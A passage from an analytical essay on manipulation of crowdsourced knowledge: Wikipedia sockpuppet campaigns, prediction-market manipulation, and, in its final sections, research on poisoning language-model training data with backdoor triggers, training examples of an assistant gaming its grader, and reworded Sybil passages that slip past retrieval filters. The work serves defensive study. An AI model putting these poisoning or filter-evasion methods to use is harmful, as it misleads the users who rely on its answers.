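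In August 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that English Wikipedia's volunteers had blocked 381 accounts in a case known as Orangemoody. The group had looked for rejected drafts about businesses and minor celebrities, then offered to get the subjects an article published for a fee. Some victims later had to pay to keep the article from being deleted. The accounts that investigators could link had been active from about April to August, but the quality of the work suggested that the scheme was older. Volunteers deleted more than 200 articles.

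This clean-up was fairly simple because the group had created whole articles, which could be deleted. Cleaning up is harder when fake accounts rewrite part of a page that other people wrote.

*Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes such a case before the American midterm elections of November 2026. On 21 September, an account called 4hgoat deleted a description of Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate in Arizona, as a moderate who worked across party lines. The account replaced it with mentions of his appearance at a 2019 panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America and his past support for public health insurance for all. A week later, it added that opponents had called him a socialist. These changes matched the Republican campaign against him.

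An administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October, nearly four weeks before the election. People had viewed the page about 10,800 times while the altered wording was up. The edit fully restored the text but could not correct what those readers had already seen.

In the ten weeks before the vote, nine accounts made 163 edits to pages about competitive races, mostly targeting candidates in five Republican-held districts that Democrats hoped to win. Administrators have since blocked 13 accounts. Some had shared devices and locations. Others were exposed when they tried to restore deleted text within minutes or hours of an earlier account's block.

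The rewrite of Shah's page also relied more on selecting facts than on inventing them, so a fact-checker who looked only for false sentences might have passed most of it. The attacks on Bayesian models that only repeat or delete real observations work in a similar way.

Other campaigns lasted longer. WikiZédia, a network that supported a candidate in the 2022 French presidential election, was active for eight months. The Wikimedia Foundation concluded in a statement that the group had run a disinformation campaign meant to influence the result. The Foundation banned four people and warned three.

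In January 2026 the journalist Claire Wilmot reported that the London firm Portland Communications had used a contractor to covertly edit Wikipedia pages for its clients for about a decade. Portland said it strictly follows every platform's guidelines. Wikipedia's public records gave Wilmot a great deal of evidence to corroborate her sources, she told Mantzarlis, but she needed those sources to know where to look.

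*How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that almost 28,000 people or groups have been caught running deceptive accounts. The figure doesn't measure how many have never been caught.

### Edits that outlast their authors

Banning a Wikipedia editor does not remove what the editor has already written. Wikipedia's rules let anyone revert edits that a banned person makes in defiance of the ban, but earlier edits stay unless somebody objects to them one by one.

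The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, examines this gap in *Damage Done* (2026). In early 2025 Wikipedia's arbitrators banned several editors from articles on Israel and Palestine after a long conflict over those pages. According to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), the League found that nobody had systematically reviewed the banned editors' work. On six prominent articles, including those on Hamas, Zionism and the Gaza war, 91 percent of one banned editor's changes were still in place. The League considers this harmful partly because AI developers train models on these pages.

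It also reported that openly coordinated editing had fallen by about 95 percent, and that 19 accounts, 11 of them new to its list, were continuing the work more quietly. Those 11 had made the latest edit on about 60 percent of the 229 articles that two or more of the 19 had edited.

The League is a party to this dispute. Wikipedia's editors decided in 2024 not to treat it as a reliable source on the conflict, although the Wikimedia Foundation (2024) stressed that they still considered it generally reliable on other subjects. When the arbitrators issued their bans, the League named several of the editors, including the one whose edits it later counted, as part of a campaign against its credibility (ADL, 2025). This does not make its counts wrong, but the League itself chose which edits to call biased.

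A volunteer writing as M4V3R1CK32 reviewed some of the League's examples for The Signpost (2026), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run. The most striking example was the removal of some 17,000 characters about the atrocities of 7 October from the article on the Gaza war. The volunteer found that the editor who removed the text had restored it in the next edit, then summarized it, cutting it from 754 words to 327.

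The League also objected to an editor moving about 4,000 words of criticism from the article on Hamas to a separate page three days after the attack. M4V3R1CK32 points out that the article was over 18,000 words long, above the length at which Wikipedia's guideline recommends a split, and that the text was moved intact. But M4V3R1CK32 also thinks the editor should have discussed the move first, and can see why people might find it unfair.

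The volunteer judged 68 of the banned editor's 87 changes to the Gaza war article to be within the guidelines and 19 to deserve another look. This was one person's admittedly subjective review, and the Foundation had no part in it. The review still seems to me a better measure than the survival rate, because good edits survive as well as bad ones. It also partly supports the League, since nobody had taken a second look at those 19 changes, more than a fifth of the total.

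Those 87 edits took several hours to review, and the editors under sanction had made thousands. At 25 edits an hour, one volunteer would need 200 hours to review five thousand. Other editors had also changed the Gaza war article more than 3,000 times since the banned editor's last edit, so volunteers can no longer remove much of the old work without disrupting later changes.

A Bayesian repository would have an advantage here, because the engineer can divide out an account's reports no matter how many reports came later. She would still have to choose between removing all of the account's reports and judging each one. Removing all 87 edits would have discarded 68 sound ones along with 19 doubtful ones. If the landowner's accounts filed true gauge readings for three years before they lied about the levee, deleting all their reports would leave a three-year gap in the river's record.

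Wikipedia's arbitrators rule on how editors behave and leave disputes about content to other editors. A 2023 case about the history of the Holocaust in Poland followed an article that the historian Shira Klein had co-written. In Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, she objects that the arbitrators banned two editors from the topic but did nothing about the misuse of sources.

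The Yeshiva World's *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them* (2026) lists the League's demands of the Foundation, which include checking the identities of editors who work on sensitive subjects and ending anonymous editing. That would make sockpuppets harder to run. M4V3R1CK32 replies that governments would demand the records and use them to hunt down editors, and that the Foundation's best protection for volunteers is not to hold them.

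### When administrators do the reverting

Whoever controls the power to revert edits can remove good edits as easily as bad ones. On Croatian Wikipedia, a group of nationalist administrators reverted the edits of people trying to correct them.

In 2013, editors publicly warned of far-right propaganda on the site. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) describes how the group took over the site's governance, blocked and banned its opponents, and ran a network of fake accounts to keep control. The history of every page remained available throughout, but an editor who restored an accurate version could expect an administrator to undo the change and block their account.

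The Foundation banned one leading administrator from all its projects in late 2020, about seven years after the public complaints. In 2021 it published an assessment by an outside expert, who found that the group had systematically distorted articles, especially on Croatia's fascist state during the Second World War. By then other editors had begun to regain control of the site. The people who could break the group's hold came largely from outside it and acted long after the evidence was public.

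HKFP's *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation removed seven prominent Chinese Wikipedia editors that September. The editors' group urged other mainland editors to resist.

Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that on 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six administrators and very active editors of Serbian Wikipedia from all Wikimedia projects. Serbian magazines had earlier accused the site of nationalist and pro-government bias. After the bans, three more administrators gave up their powers.

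The Foundation published no explanation, as is usual with its bans. Filip Maljković, an administrator who sits on the board of Wikimedia Serbia, told the magazine *Vreme* that neither he nor his organisation knew how the Foundation had reached its decision. An experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six did not seem to be a coordinated group and that they included supporters and opponents of the government.

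Keeping the reasons for the bans secret may protect the people who complained, but it makes the clean-up harder because volunteers can't tell which of the six users' edits to review. In *Vreme*, one anonymous user welcomed the bans but said that repairing the damage would still take a lot of work.

A group that controlled the most popular trust models in a shared world model could silence gauge-keepers in much the same way, by marking down everyone who contradicted the group.

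### Fewer people to watch more pages

All these repairs need volunteers. Ryan McGrady, who studies social media at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, analysed two decades of blocks on English Wikipedia in *The block log* (2025) and discussed the results in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (2026).

Most of the recent rise in the 20 million blocks comes from bots that block proxies, which hide where a user is connecting from. Manipulators often use proxies, but so do some honest contributors. Vandalism used to account for most of the remaining blocks and now accounts for about a quarter, while promotion and sockpuppetry have grown. Administrators also block people for longer and more often give a vague reason such as "disruption". McGrady thinks this suggests the workforce is under strain, and warns that newcomers who don't understand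 why they were blocked tend to leave or refuse to change.

English Wikipedia has had about 40,000 regular contributors since 2010, but it grew from one million articles in 2006 to seven million in 2025. It has slightly more than 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011. Bluerasberry and colleagues report that 411 of them were active in April 2026, a record low. For many years, a tenth of the administrators made about 80 percent of the blocks. That share fell to 37 percent in 2024, mainly because one extremely busy administrator changed their habits.

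Text from language models adds to the volunteers' work. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using these models to write articles, with exceptions for light copy-editing and for translation. The rule lets volunteers remove such text more quickly, but someone still has to recognise it.

*Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 language editions of Wikipedia and found that more than half had gained administrators since 2018, but almost two-thirds of the most active editions had lost some.

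Small editions are in a much weaker position. Serbian Wikipedia has over 704,000 articles and just ten active administrators, or about 70,000 articles per administrator. The English edition has about 17,000 per active administrator, and far more ordinary editors. Even in the English edition, Gustafson finds that the most popular articles are generally good but less prominent ones don't consistently get enough attention. She has recently corrected bias in articles on Balkan politicians, gay rights in Nigeria and businessmen outside the United States.

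A flood model for one small river would probably get about as much attention as one of those articles. It would also be harder to check, because a reader can recognise a slanted sentence but is unlikely to notice that a parameter in a program is slightly too low. An editor can compare a sentence with a published source, but the engineer would need a measurement of the river to check the parameter.

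## Whether contact with outcomes defeats manipulators: forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Premise 5 is that such measurements arrive with little delay, so they soon contradict a false model. Prediction markets test this daily. People bet on future events, and once the outcome is known, those who were wrong lose money to those who were right.

In the simplest kind of market, a share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. These prices can be very accurate when outcomes are known quickly. Kalshi, an American exchange, takes bets on the next day's high temperature in several cities. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compares five years of Kalshi's prices with public forecasts for seven cities. In six of them, the market beat the National Blend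 of Models, the most accurate single public forecast. Across all seven, the market's typical error after one hour of trading was about 10 percent smaller than the National Blend's.

### Wealth that works like reputation

A market is also the closest existing system to what Kaufmann and Leventov propose, because a trader's money serves as a reputation score. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that when traders use the Kelly betting strategy, money moves between them exactly as Bayes' rule would move weight between them.

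The strategy is the *Kelly criterion*, which makes a bettor's wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. If the price is $m$ and a trader believes the probability is $p$, and $p$ is higher, she stakes a fraction

$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of her wealth on the event. If $p$ is lower, she stakes $(m-p)/m$ against it. The two sides balance when the price equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth.

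Suppose a keeper with $60 thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the river will pass 4 metres tomorrow. The landowner has $40 and bets as if the chance were 30 percent. The price settles at

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60.$$

The keeper spends half her money, $30, on 50 shares. The landowner spends half of his, $20, on 50 shares in the opposite outcome at 40 cents each. If the river passes 4 metres, she ends with $80 and he ends with $20.

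Bayes' rule gives the same split. An observer who starts with 60 percent confidence in the keeper and 40 percent in the landowner multiplies these figures by 0.8 and 0.3, the probabilities they gave to what happened. After rescaling, the keeper has 80 percent. This works for any Kelly bettor, because a stake of $fw$ buys $fw/m$ shares, so her wealth after the event is

$$w\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{m}\right) = w\,\frac{p}{m}.$$

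Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders with fixed beliefs. After 15 rounds, in ten of which the event happened, the distribution of wealth across those beliefs almost exactly matched a Bayesian posterior. The price closely tracked the observed frequency, although no individual trader had learned anything.

The landowner gains nothing by splitting his $40 among forty accounts. Each account stakes 50 cents, the price stays at 60 cents, and after high water the accounts hold $20 in total. On a site that averages everyone's forecasts equally, the same forty accounts would lower the average to 31 percent.

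The landowner can still bring more money, and he doesn't have to follow the Kelly criterion. He could push the price down to 35 percent by staking $77 against high water, though he would lose the $77 if the river rose. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the market's total loss stays close to the best trader's, which is the same guarantee that a weighted mixture of forecasts has. But the guarantee applies only to a fixed pool of money, and a landowner who stands to make $100,000 from a reassuring forecast can refill his account many times.

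### When other traders undo the damage

Many economists expect such attacks to fail, because anyone who pushes a price away from the truth gives better-informed traders a chance to profit. Hanson and Oprea (2009) modeled this mathematically in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. In their model, a manipulator wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know. On average, the target has no effect on the price. Uncertainty about the target makes informed trading more profitable, so more people become informed, and the price can end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

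In the river market, a landowner who bets $20,000 that the levee is sound would give an engineering firm a good reason to spend $5,000 inspecting it. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* makes the same argument and adds that it is easy to misread. A manipulator moves the price if everyone else's trades stay the same. In theory, other traders respond to the prospect of manipulation, but this requires enough people with money and a way to find out the truth.

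Laboratory experiments gave the theory some early support. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, describe an experiment published by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in 2006, in which traders held partial clues about an asset's value and some earned a bonus for a higher median price. The others knew which way these traders would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, added observers who had to forecast the asset's value from the market. Some traders earned a bonus when the observers' forecasts matched a target. These traders tried to move prices, but this did not make the forecasts less accurate.

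Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, looked for manipulation in real election markets. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the TradeSports exchange sold so heavily that the price of George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, its effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An attack in September had lowered the price by 13 points, and its effect remained measurable for about 45 minutes.

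The October attack was a cheap way to get a false price into the news. It involved $20,000 and got into the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly and newspapers printed the odds. Bets in 1916 totaled $158 million in 2000 dollars. They found 19 occasions when newspapers reported allegations that someone had deliberately moved the odds. In presidential races, the odds jumped by about 3.5 points on the day of the alleged attack and returned to their earlier range two days later. The effects seem to have lasted longer in state and city races.

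Their third test was an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Market before the 2000 presidential election. One of them made eleven planned trades, choosing which side to back by a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index so that the trades carried no information. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2 percent of the market's volume. The average return was 4 percent in the first half hour. Half of that disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve, although the effect of trades later in the campaign took a full day to fade.

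### When the distortion lasts

A determined trader with enough money can hold a price in place for longer. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined every transaction in the 2012 presidential market on the exchange Intrade. One account lost almost $7 million betting on Mitt Romney and placed about a third of the money bet on him in the two weeks before the election.

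On the afternoon of election day, traders noticed offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama shares at 70 to 71. Anyone who wanted to push the price higher had to buy all of these first, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. The records show that most of the offers came from the account backing Romney. Obama's price stayed near 70 for hours, while on Betfair, a rival exchange, it moved with the news. The account spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening. It withdrew at about nine o'clock, as polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state, and Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's level.

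The trader may simply have believed that Romney would win, although the same bet was cheaper on Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi think the trader was more likely trying to influence donors, campaign morale or voters, but they doubt that this achieved much, because anyone could see that Betfair's prices implied a lower chance of a Romney win. Over the whole campaign, Intrade's forecasts were as well calibrated as sophisticated averages of polls.

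An experiment on Manifold, a site where users bet with play money, gives better evidence about small distortions. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They pushed prices up by 5 percentage points in one group and down by 5 in another, and left the third alone. They then measured the gap between the first two groups.

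| Time since the bets | Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Share of the gap undone |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10.0 | 0% |
| One week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

No bet cost more than 200 units of play money, or about $2. Users could turn their winnings into charitable donations, so the currency had some value. In a follow-up with real money, Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 markets by 4 points each, at an average cost of $15.72. The effect shrank over the next six days but did not disappear.

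Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. In the first week, other traders undid 33 percent of the push in the busier half of the markets and 17 percent in the quieter half. They undid 47 percent when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23 percent when it did not, though this difference was only weakly significant.

An outside estimate probably helps because traders otherwise learn from the price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders reversed about 40 percent of a manipulator's price change when they formed their beliefs without looking at the price, and none of it when they adopted the price as their belief. An attacker who moves the price can therefore persuade the traders who would have corrected it, and their agreement then looks like corroboration although it adds no evidence.

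These results can be reconciled with Rhode and Strumpf's. A fall of 44 points in three minutes is obviously strange, and traders in a busy presidential market corrected it at once. A 5-point change in a market with 27 traders, the average on Manifold, looks like ordinary disagreement. The eleven trades in Iowa were also too few to reveal a small lasting effect. A market on one small river would probably resemble Manifold's markets more than a presidential election market.

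Manipulators can do more harm when they don't mind losing money. Deck and colleagues deliberately favored the manipulators in their experiment, who knew the asset's true value, had plenty of cash, and earned money only when observers made wrong forecasts. These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to pool information and misled the observers. But they mostly affected completed trades. The unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative, so an engineer who looked only at the last price would miss useful information.

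Fear of manipulation can also do damage. In Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's experiment, reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, managers made too little use of market prices when they suspected manipulation, and chose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market. The firm that sells private flood forecasts would benefit from this kind of distrust.

A trader can also make a market look busier than it is by *wash trading*, or trading with himself through several accounts. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that wash trading made up about a quarter of the volume over three years on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based exchange. Wash trades need not move the price. Rhode and Strumpf found 27 accusations of wash bets or bluffs in New York's old betting markets, which had little or no effect on the odds. But if the engineer takes high volume as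 a sign that a price is hard to manipulate, she may trust a price more than she should because of wash trading.

### Changing the recorded outcome

A market penalizes false forecasts only if it records the true outcome. On Manifold, the user who writes a question usually decides which outcome is recorded. On larger exchanges, the rules name a source or procedure for determining the outcome, and an attacker can target that instead of the price.

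Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who have one vote per token. In March 2025 they voted that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. About $7 million had been bet on the question. According to press reports, one holder cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Voting by token defeats Sybil attacks, because splitting tokens among accounts adds no votes, but it did not prevent a rich holder from having this much influence.

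Another case involved the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank whose map of the front line in Ukraine settled bets on which towns Russia had captured. In November 2025, an unauthorised edit to the map showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad shortly before a bet was due to settle. The institute soon removed the edit. It had made the map to inform people about the war and had not designed it to protect gamblers' money.

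A false outcome also corrupts reputations. Suppose the landowner tampers with the gauge so that it shows low water on a night when the river passes 4 metres. In the earlier example, the keeper's $60 would fall to $30 and the landowner's $40 would rise to $70. If he did this three times and both kept the same beliefs, the keeper would have 3.4 percent of the money. The Bayesian arithmetic would still be correct, but the money would go to the person who falsified the reading.

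The landowner may find it easier to interfere with one gauge than to persuade a crowd. A market would be safer if it used several independent gauges and delayed payment, or if it relied on an institution with a strong interest in accuracy. Kalshi has taken a step in that direction. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi will use The Weather Company's data to verify outcomes in some of its weather markets, a category on pace for $1.1 billion in trading a year.

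Some bettors can change the outcome they are betting on. One person can start a wildfire, whereas nobody can do much about tomorrow's temperature across a city. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reports that some markets take bets on wildfires and that experts have warned this could lead to disaster. Someone who bet that a levee would fail could similarly profit by damaging it.

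Exchanges can investigate suspicious bets after they are placed. Gillison (2026) reports in *Polymarket stands ready to fight misconduct as US midterms loom* that Polymarket's new head of investigations considered the exchange fully prepared to police trading around the November elections. An investigator who can freeze an account or withhold a payment is a useful defence, but is also the kind of central authority that Gaia was meant to do without.

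### Forecasters who compete for rank

Metaculus asks people for probabilities and scores them without taking bets. Its main community forecast is a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. One extreme forecast barely moves the median, but someone with many accounts can still shift it on a question that few people have answered. Weighting forecasters by their records would reduce the influence of new accounts, but an attacker with a good record would lose no money by damaging it with one false forecast.

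Prizes and leaderboards can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how this fails when only the top scorer wins. Suppose two people forecast one event. The first believes its probability is 80 percent, and the second reports 90 percent. If the first reports 80 percent, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she reports 95 percent, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80 percent chance.

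This also happens in practice. In 2017, the data-science site Kaggle ran a contest to predict college basketball games. The winner said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with no element of chance cannot always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Their solution is a lottery in which forecasters who score better relative to the others have a better chance of winning. With many independent questions, they hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

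Extra accounts weaken both kinds of contest. In the lottery, equally accurate accounts have equal chances, so someone who controlled forty of the sixty accounts would win a single-question contest two times in three. In an ordinary contest, he could spread extreme forecasts on both sides of every question across his accounts, then keep only the one with the best record. He would gain nothing from this in a market, because the losses on his other accounts would offset the winning account's gains.

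Software can now earn such records too, and Metaculus runs contests for AI systems as well as for people. A town could use these systems to get an outside estimate for questions that few people answer, which might make its markets harder to manipulate. But the landowner could also use them to build good records for forty accounts without hiring any skilled forecasters.

### Which questions reality answers in time

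Many claims in a shared world model would resolve as quickly as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. Results for river levels, rainfall, electricity demand and delivery times become public within days, and results for crop yields every season. Premise 5 is largely right for these claims, provided that the attacker doesn't control the measurement and the town can tolerate some bad days.

Rare disasters take far longer. Suppose one model gives the levee a 2 percent chance of failing each year, another gives it 1 percent, and the first is right. The log odds between the models grow, on average, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

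$$0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} + 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 0.0039 \text{ per year}.$$

Starting from even odds, the engineer would need about 765 years of outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better model. The same calculation gives 37 days for a daily event to which the correct model assigns a probability of 60 percent and the other model 40 percent.

She could learn faster by pooling results from similar levees. If they failed independently, a hundred of them would provide 765 years' worth of outcomes in under eight years. But levees on the same river tend to face the same floods, so she would need data from many rivers. She would also have to know which levees are really alike.

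Traders also have little reason to correct prices on distant questions. If a share worth 95 cents sells for 90, a buyer can expect a return of 5.6 percent. If the question takes ten years to resolve, that is about half a percent a year, less than many savings accounts pay. Rasooly and Rozzi left very distant questions out of their experiment and suggest that such questions may be relatively easy to manipulate.

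Other claims can never be checked against an outcome. If the town raises its levee, nobody will learn whether the old one would have held. A good warning can even hurt the forecaster's record. Suppose a keeper predicts that the levee will probably fail this winter, and the town reinforces it in time. The levee holds, and she gets a poor score under a simple scoring rule. The market could instead take bets on what will happen if the town does nothing, but it would have to cancel them whenever the town acted on her warning.

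The town can make some of these questions resolve sooner by paying for inspections. It might ask for forecasts of what an inspector would find at each of a hundred levees, then inspect five chosen at random after the forecasts close. The landowner wouldn't know when he made his forecast whether his levee would be inspected. Because the chance of inspection is only one in twenty, the town would have to make the penalty for a false forecast twenty times as large to deter him as much as inspecting every levee would. It would also have to collect that amount as a deposit before accepting the forecast.

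## What follows for AI systems that rely on crowdsourced models

AI systems often use crowdsourced reports before anyone has checked them, whereas an engineer who doubts a forecast can wait for an inspector's report. If the landowner uploads a false report that the levee is sound, a developer may include it in a language model's training text, a chatbot may look it up when a resident asks whether to move out, and a software agent may copy it into a memory that other agents read. Premise 2, that bad contributions only add noise, has to hold in all three cases.

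### Training data

A language model learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of documents, many from the public web. A single landowner can write only a tiny share of the web, so honest text should dilute any false text he adds.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models trained on more text take more poisoned documents to corrupt. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They wanted to create a *backdoor*, so that the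 model would behave normally until the phrase appeared and then write gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

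Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the later training that shapes how a model responds to requests. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Dilution probably fails because clean documents never contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model what to do when it appears. All the documents that do contain it come from the attacker. The landowner gains the same advantage by sending all his accounts to one levee while honest keepers spread out along the river.

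These experiments planted odd behaviours, not false beliefs about a levee. Honest documents about the same levee would presumably compete with the landowner's. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether backdoors survive the full process that turns a raw model into a public chatbot. There is strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but weaker evidence that the harm lasts.

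Adding honest data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built on a known effect in which one copy of a language model picks up a habit from another copy's output, even if the output has nothing to do with the habit. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German, however long it was trained. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others.

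They explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so training could link German to either, and it mostly picks the task. The clean lists contain the task without the German habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. If $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones, the fraction of the habit that appears when someone mentions the trigger is

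$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

$q$ measures how closely the clean data resemble the poisoned data, from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ measures how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task, and $c$ measures how strongly it resists linking the habit to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L = 0.03$ alone and $L = 0.76$ with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

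Mixing in clean examples also made harmful behavior more frequent. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which an assistant games the test that scores it, under a prompt that asks it to. Under the same prompt, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent when four-fifths of the training data was clean. In an image classifier, adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8 to 60.5 percent.

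Clean data do not always have this effect. When general instructions replaced the matching number lists, the German answers fell back to zero. Clarke and colleagues also cite studies in which clean data weakened a poison or made no difference, and their own language models were small. Still, an active repository collects many honest entries in the same format as the poisoned ones, which is the kind of clean data that did the damage. A reviewer who tested only the 5,000 lists would have approved them.

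Training can also preserve an error that the crowd has already corrected. Many developers train on Wikipedia, which publishes a full copy of itself twice a month. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated from public records how often a well-timed malicious edit would reach the copy before editors reverted it. Their estimate was 6.5 percent for English articles and about 1 to 25 percent for articles in other languages. They made no edits themselves and expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

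Premise 4, that damage can be undone, is much weaker for a trained model, because reverting a page does not change a copy already collected for training. The engineer can remove a false report from her odds by dividing by the likelihood ratio she logged for it. A language model has no such record, so the sure way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it.

### Documents retrieved at answer time

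Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A developer can correct the collection without retraining the model. But the search keeps only a few passages that closely match the question, so it discards almost all the honest text.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured how a few planted passages affect a chatbot's answers. For each of 2,982 general-knowledge questions, they had a language model write six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. They added these to 21 million passages from Wikipedia. The search step chose ten passages for the chatbot to read, and about four were fakes. Across five language models, the share of correct answers fell by 8.5 to 15.5 percentage points, and the share giving the attacker's answer rose by 13.5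 to 20.9 points.

Lee and Kim tested whether wording mattered by giving one model a fixed set of ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six passages were false, two supported the right answer and two were filler. The false passages were either near-identical copies or reworded versions of one claim.

| Six false passages | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | No answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
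| Near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Reworded versions | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

The landowner would prefer the reworded passages because he wants one particular answer. The firm that sells private forecasts would be happy with either kind, since both left more than four in five questions without a correct answer. A test that counted only how often the attacker's chosen answer appeared would have made the copies look nearly harmless.

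A filter that compares the words in each pair of passages caught all the copies but none of the reworded sets. Filters that compare meaning did better, but at a setting that caught 98.6 percent of the reworded sets, they also flagged 12.1 percent of honest pairs on the same topic. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms to 1.8 percent but caught only 85.8 percent of the reworded sets. Two other filters, including one for suspiciously predictable text, flagged at least 95 percent of the copies and of the reworded sets, but Lee and Kim give no false-alarm rate for them. These figures fit the theorem on epistemic Sybils, which states that copies cannot be reliably distinguished from corroboration using the reports alone.

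A Russian operation called the Pravda network has apparently tried something similar on the open web. Its roughly 150 sites republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages and attract few human readers. In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

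Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. They argued that chatbots cite the network mainly when a search on a narrow topic finds little from better sources, a gap that researchers call a *data void*.

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts were designed to elicit a false answer. This is a fair way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't reliably show how often ordinary users encounter them. If Alyukov and colleagues are right about data voids, honest data do help against this kind of attack, provided that somebody has written about the exact question. Few people write about a particular levee on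 a small river, so publishing a single inspection report might protect residents better than improving the filter.

### Votes and shared memories

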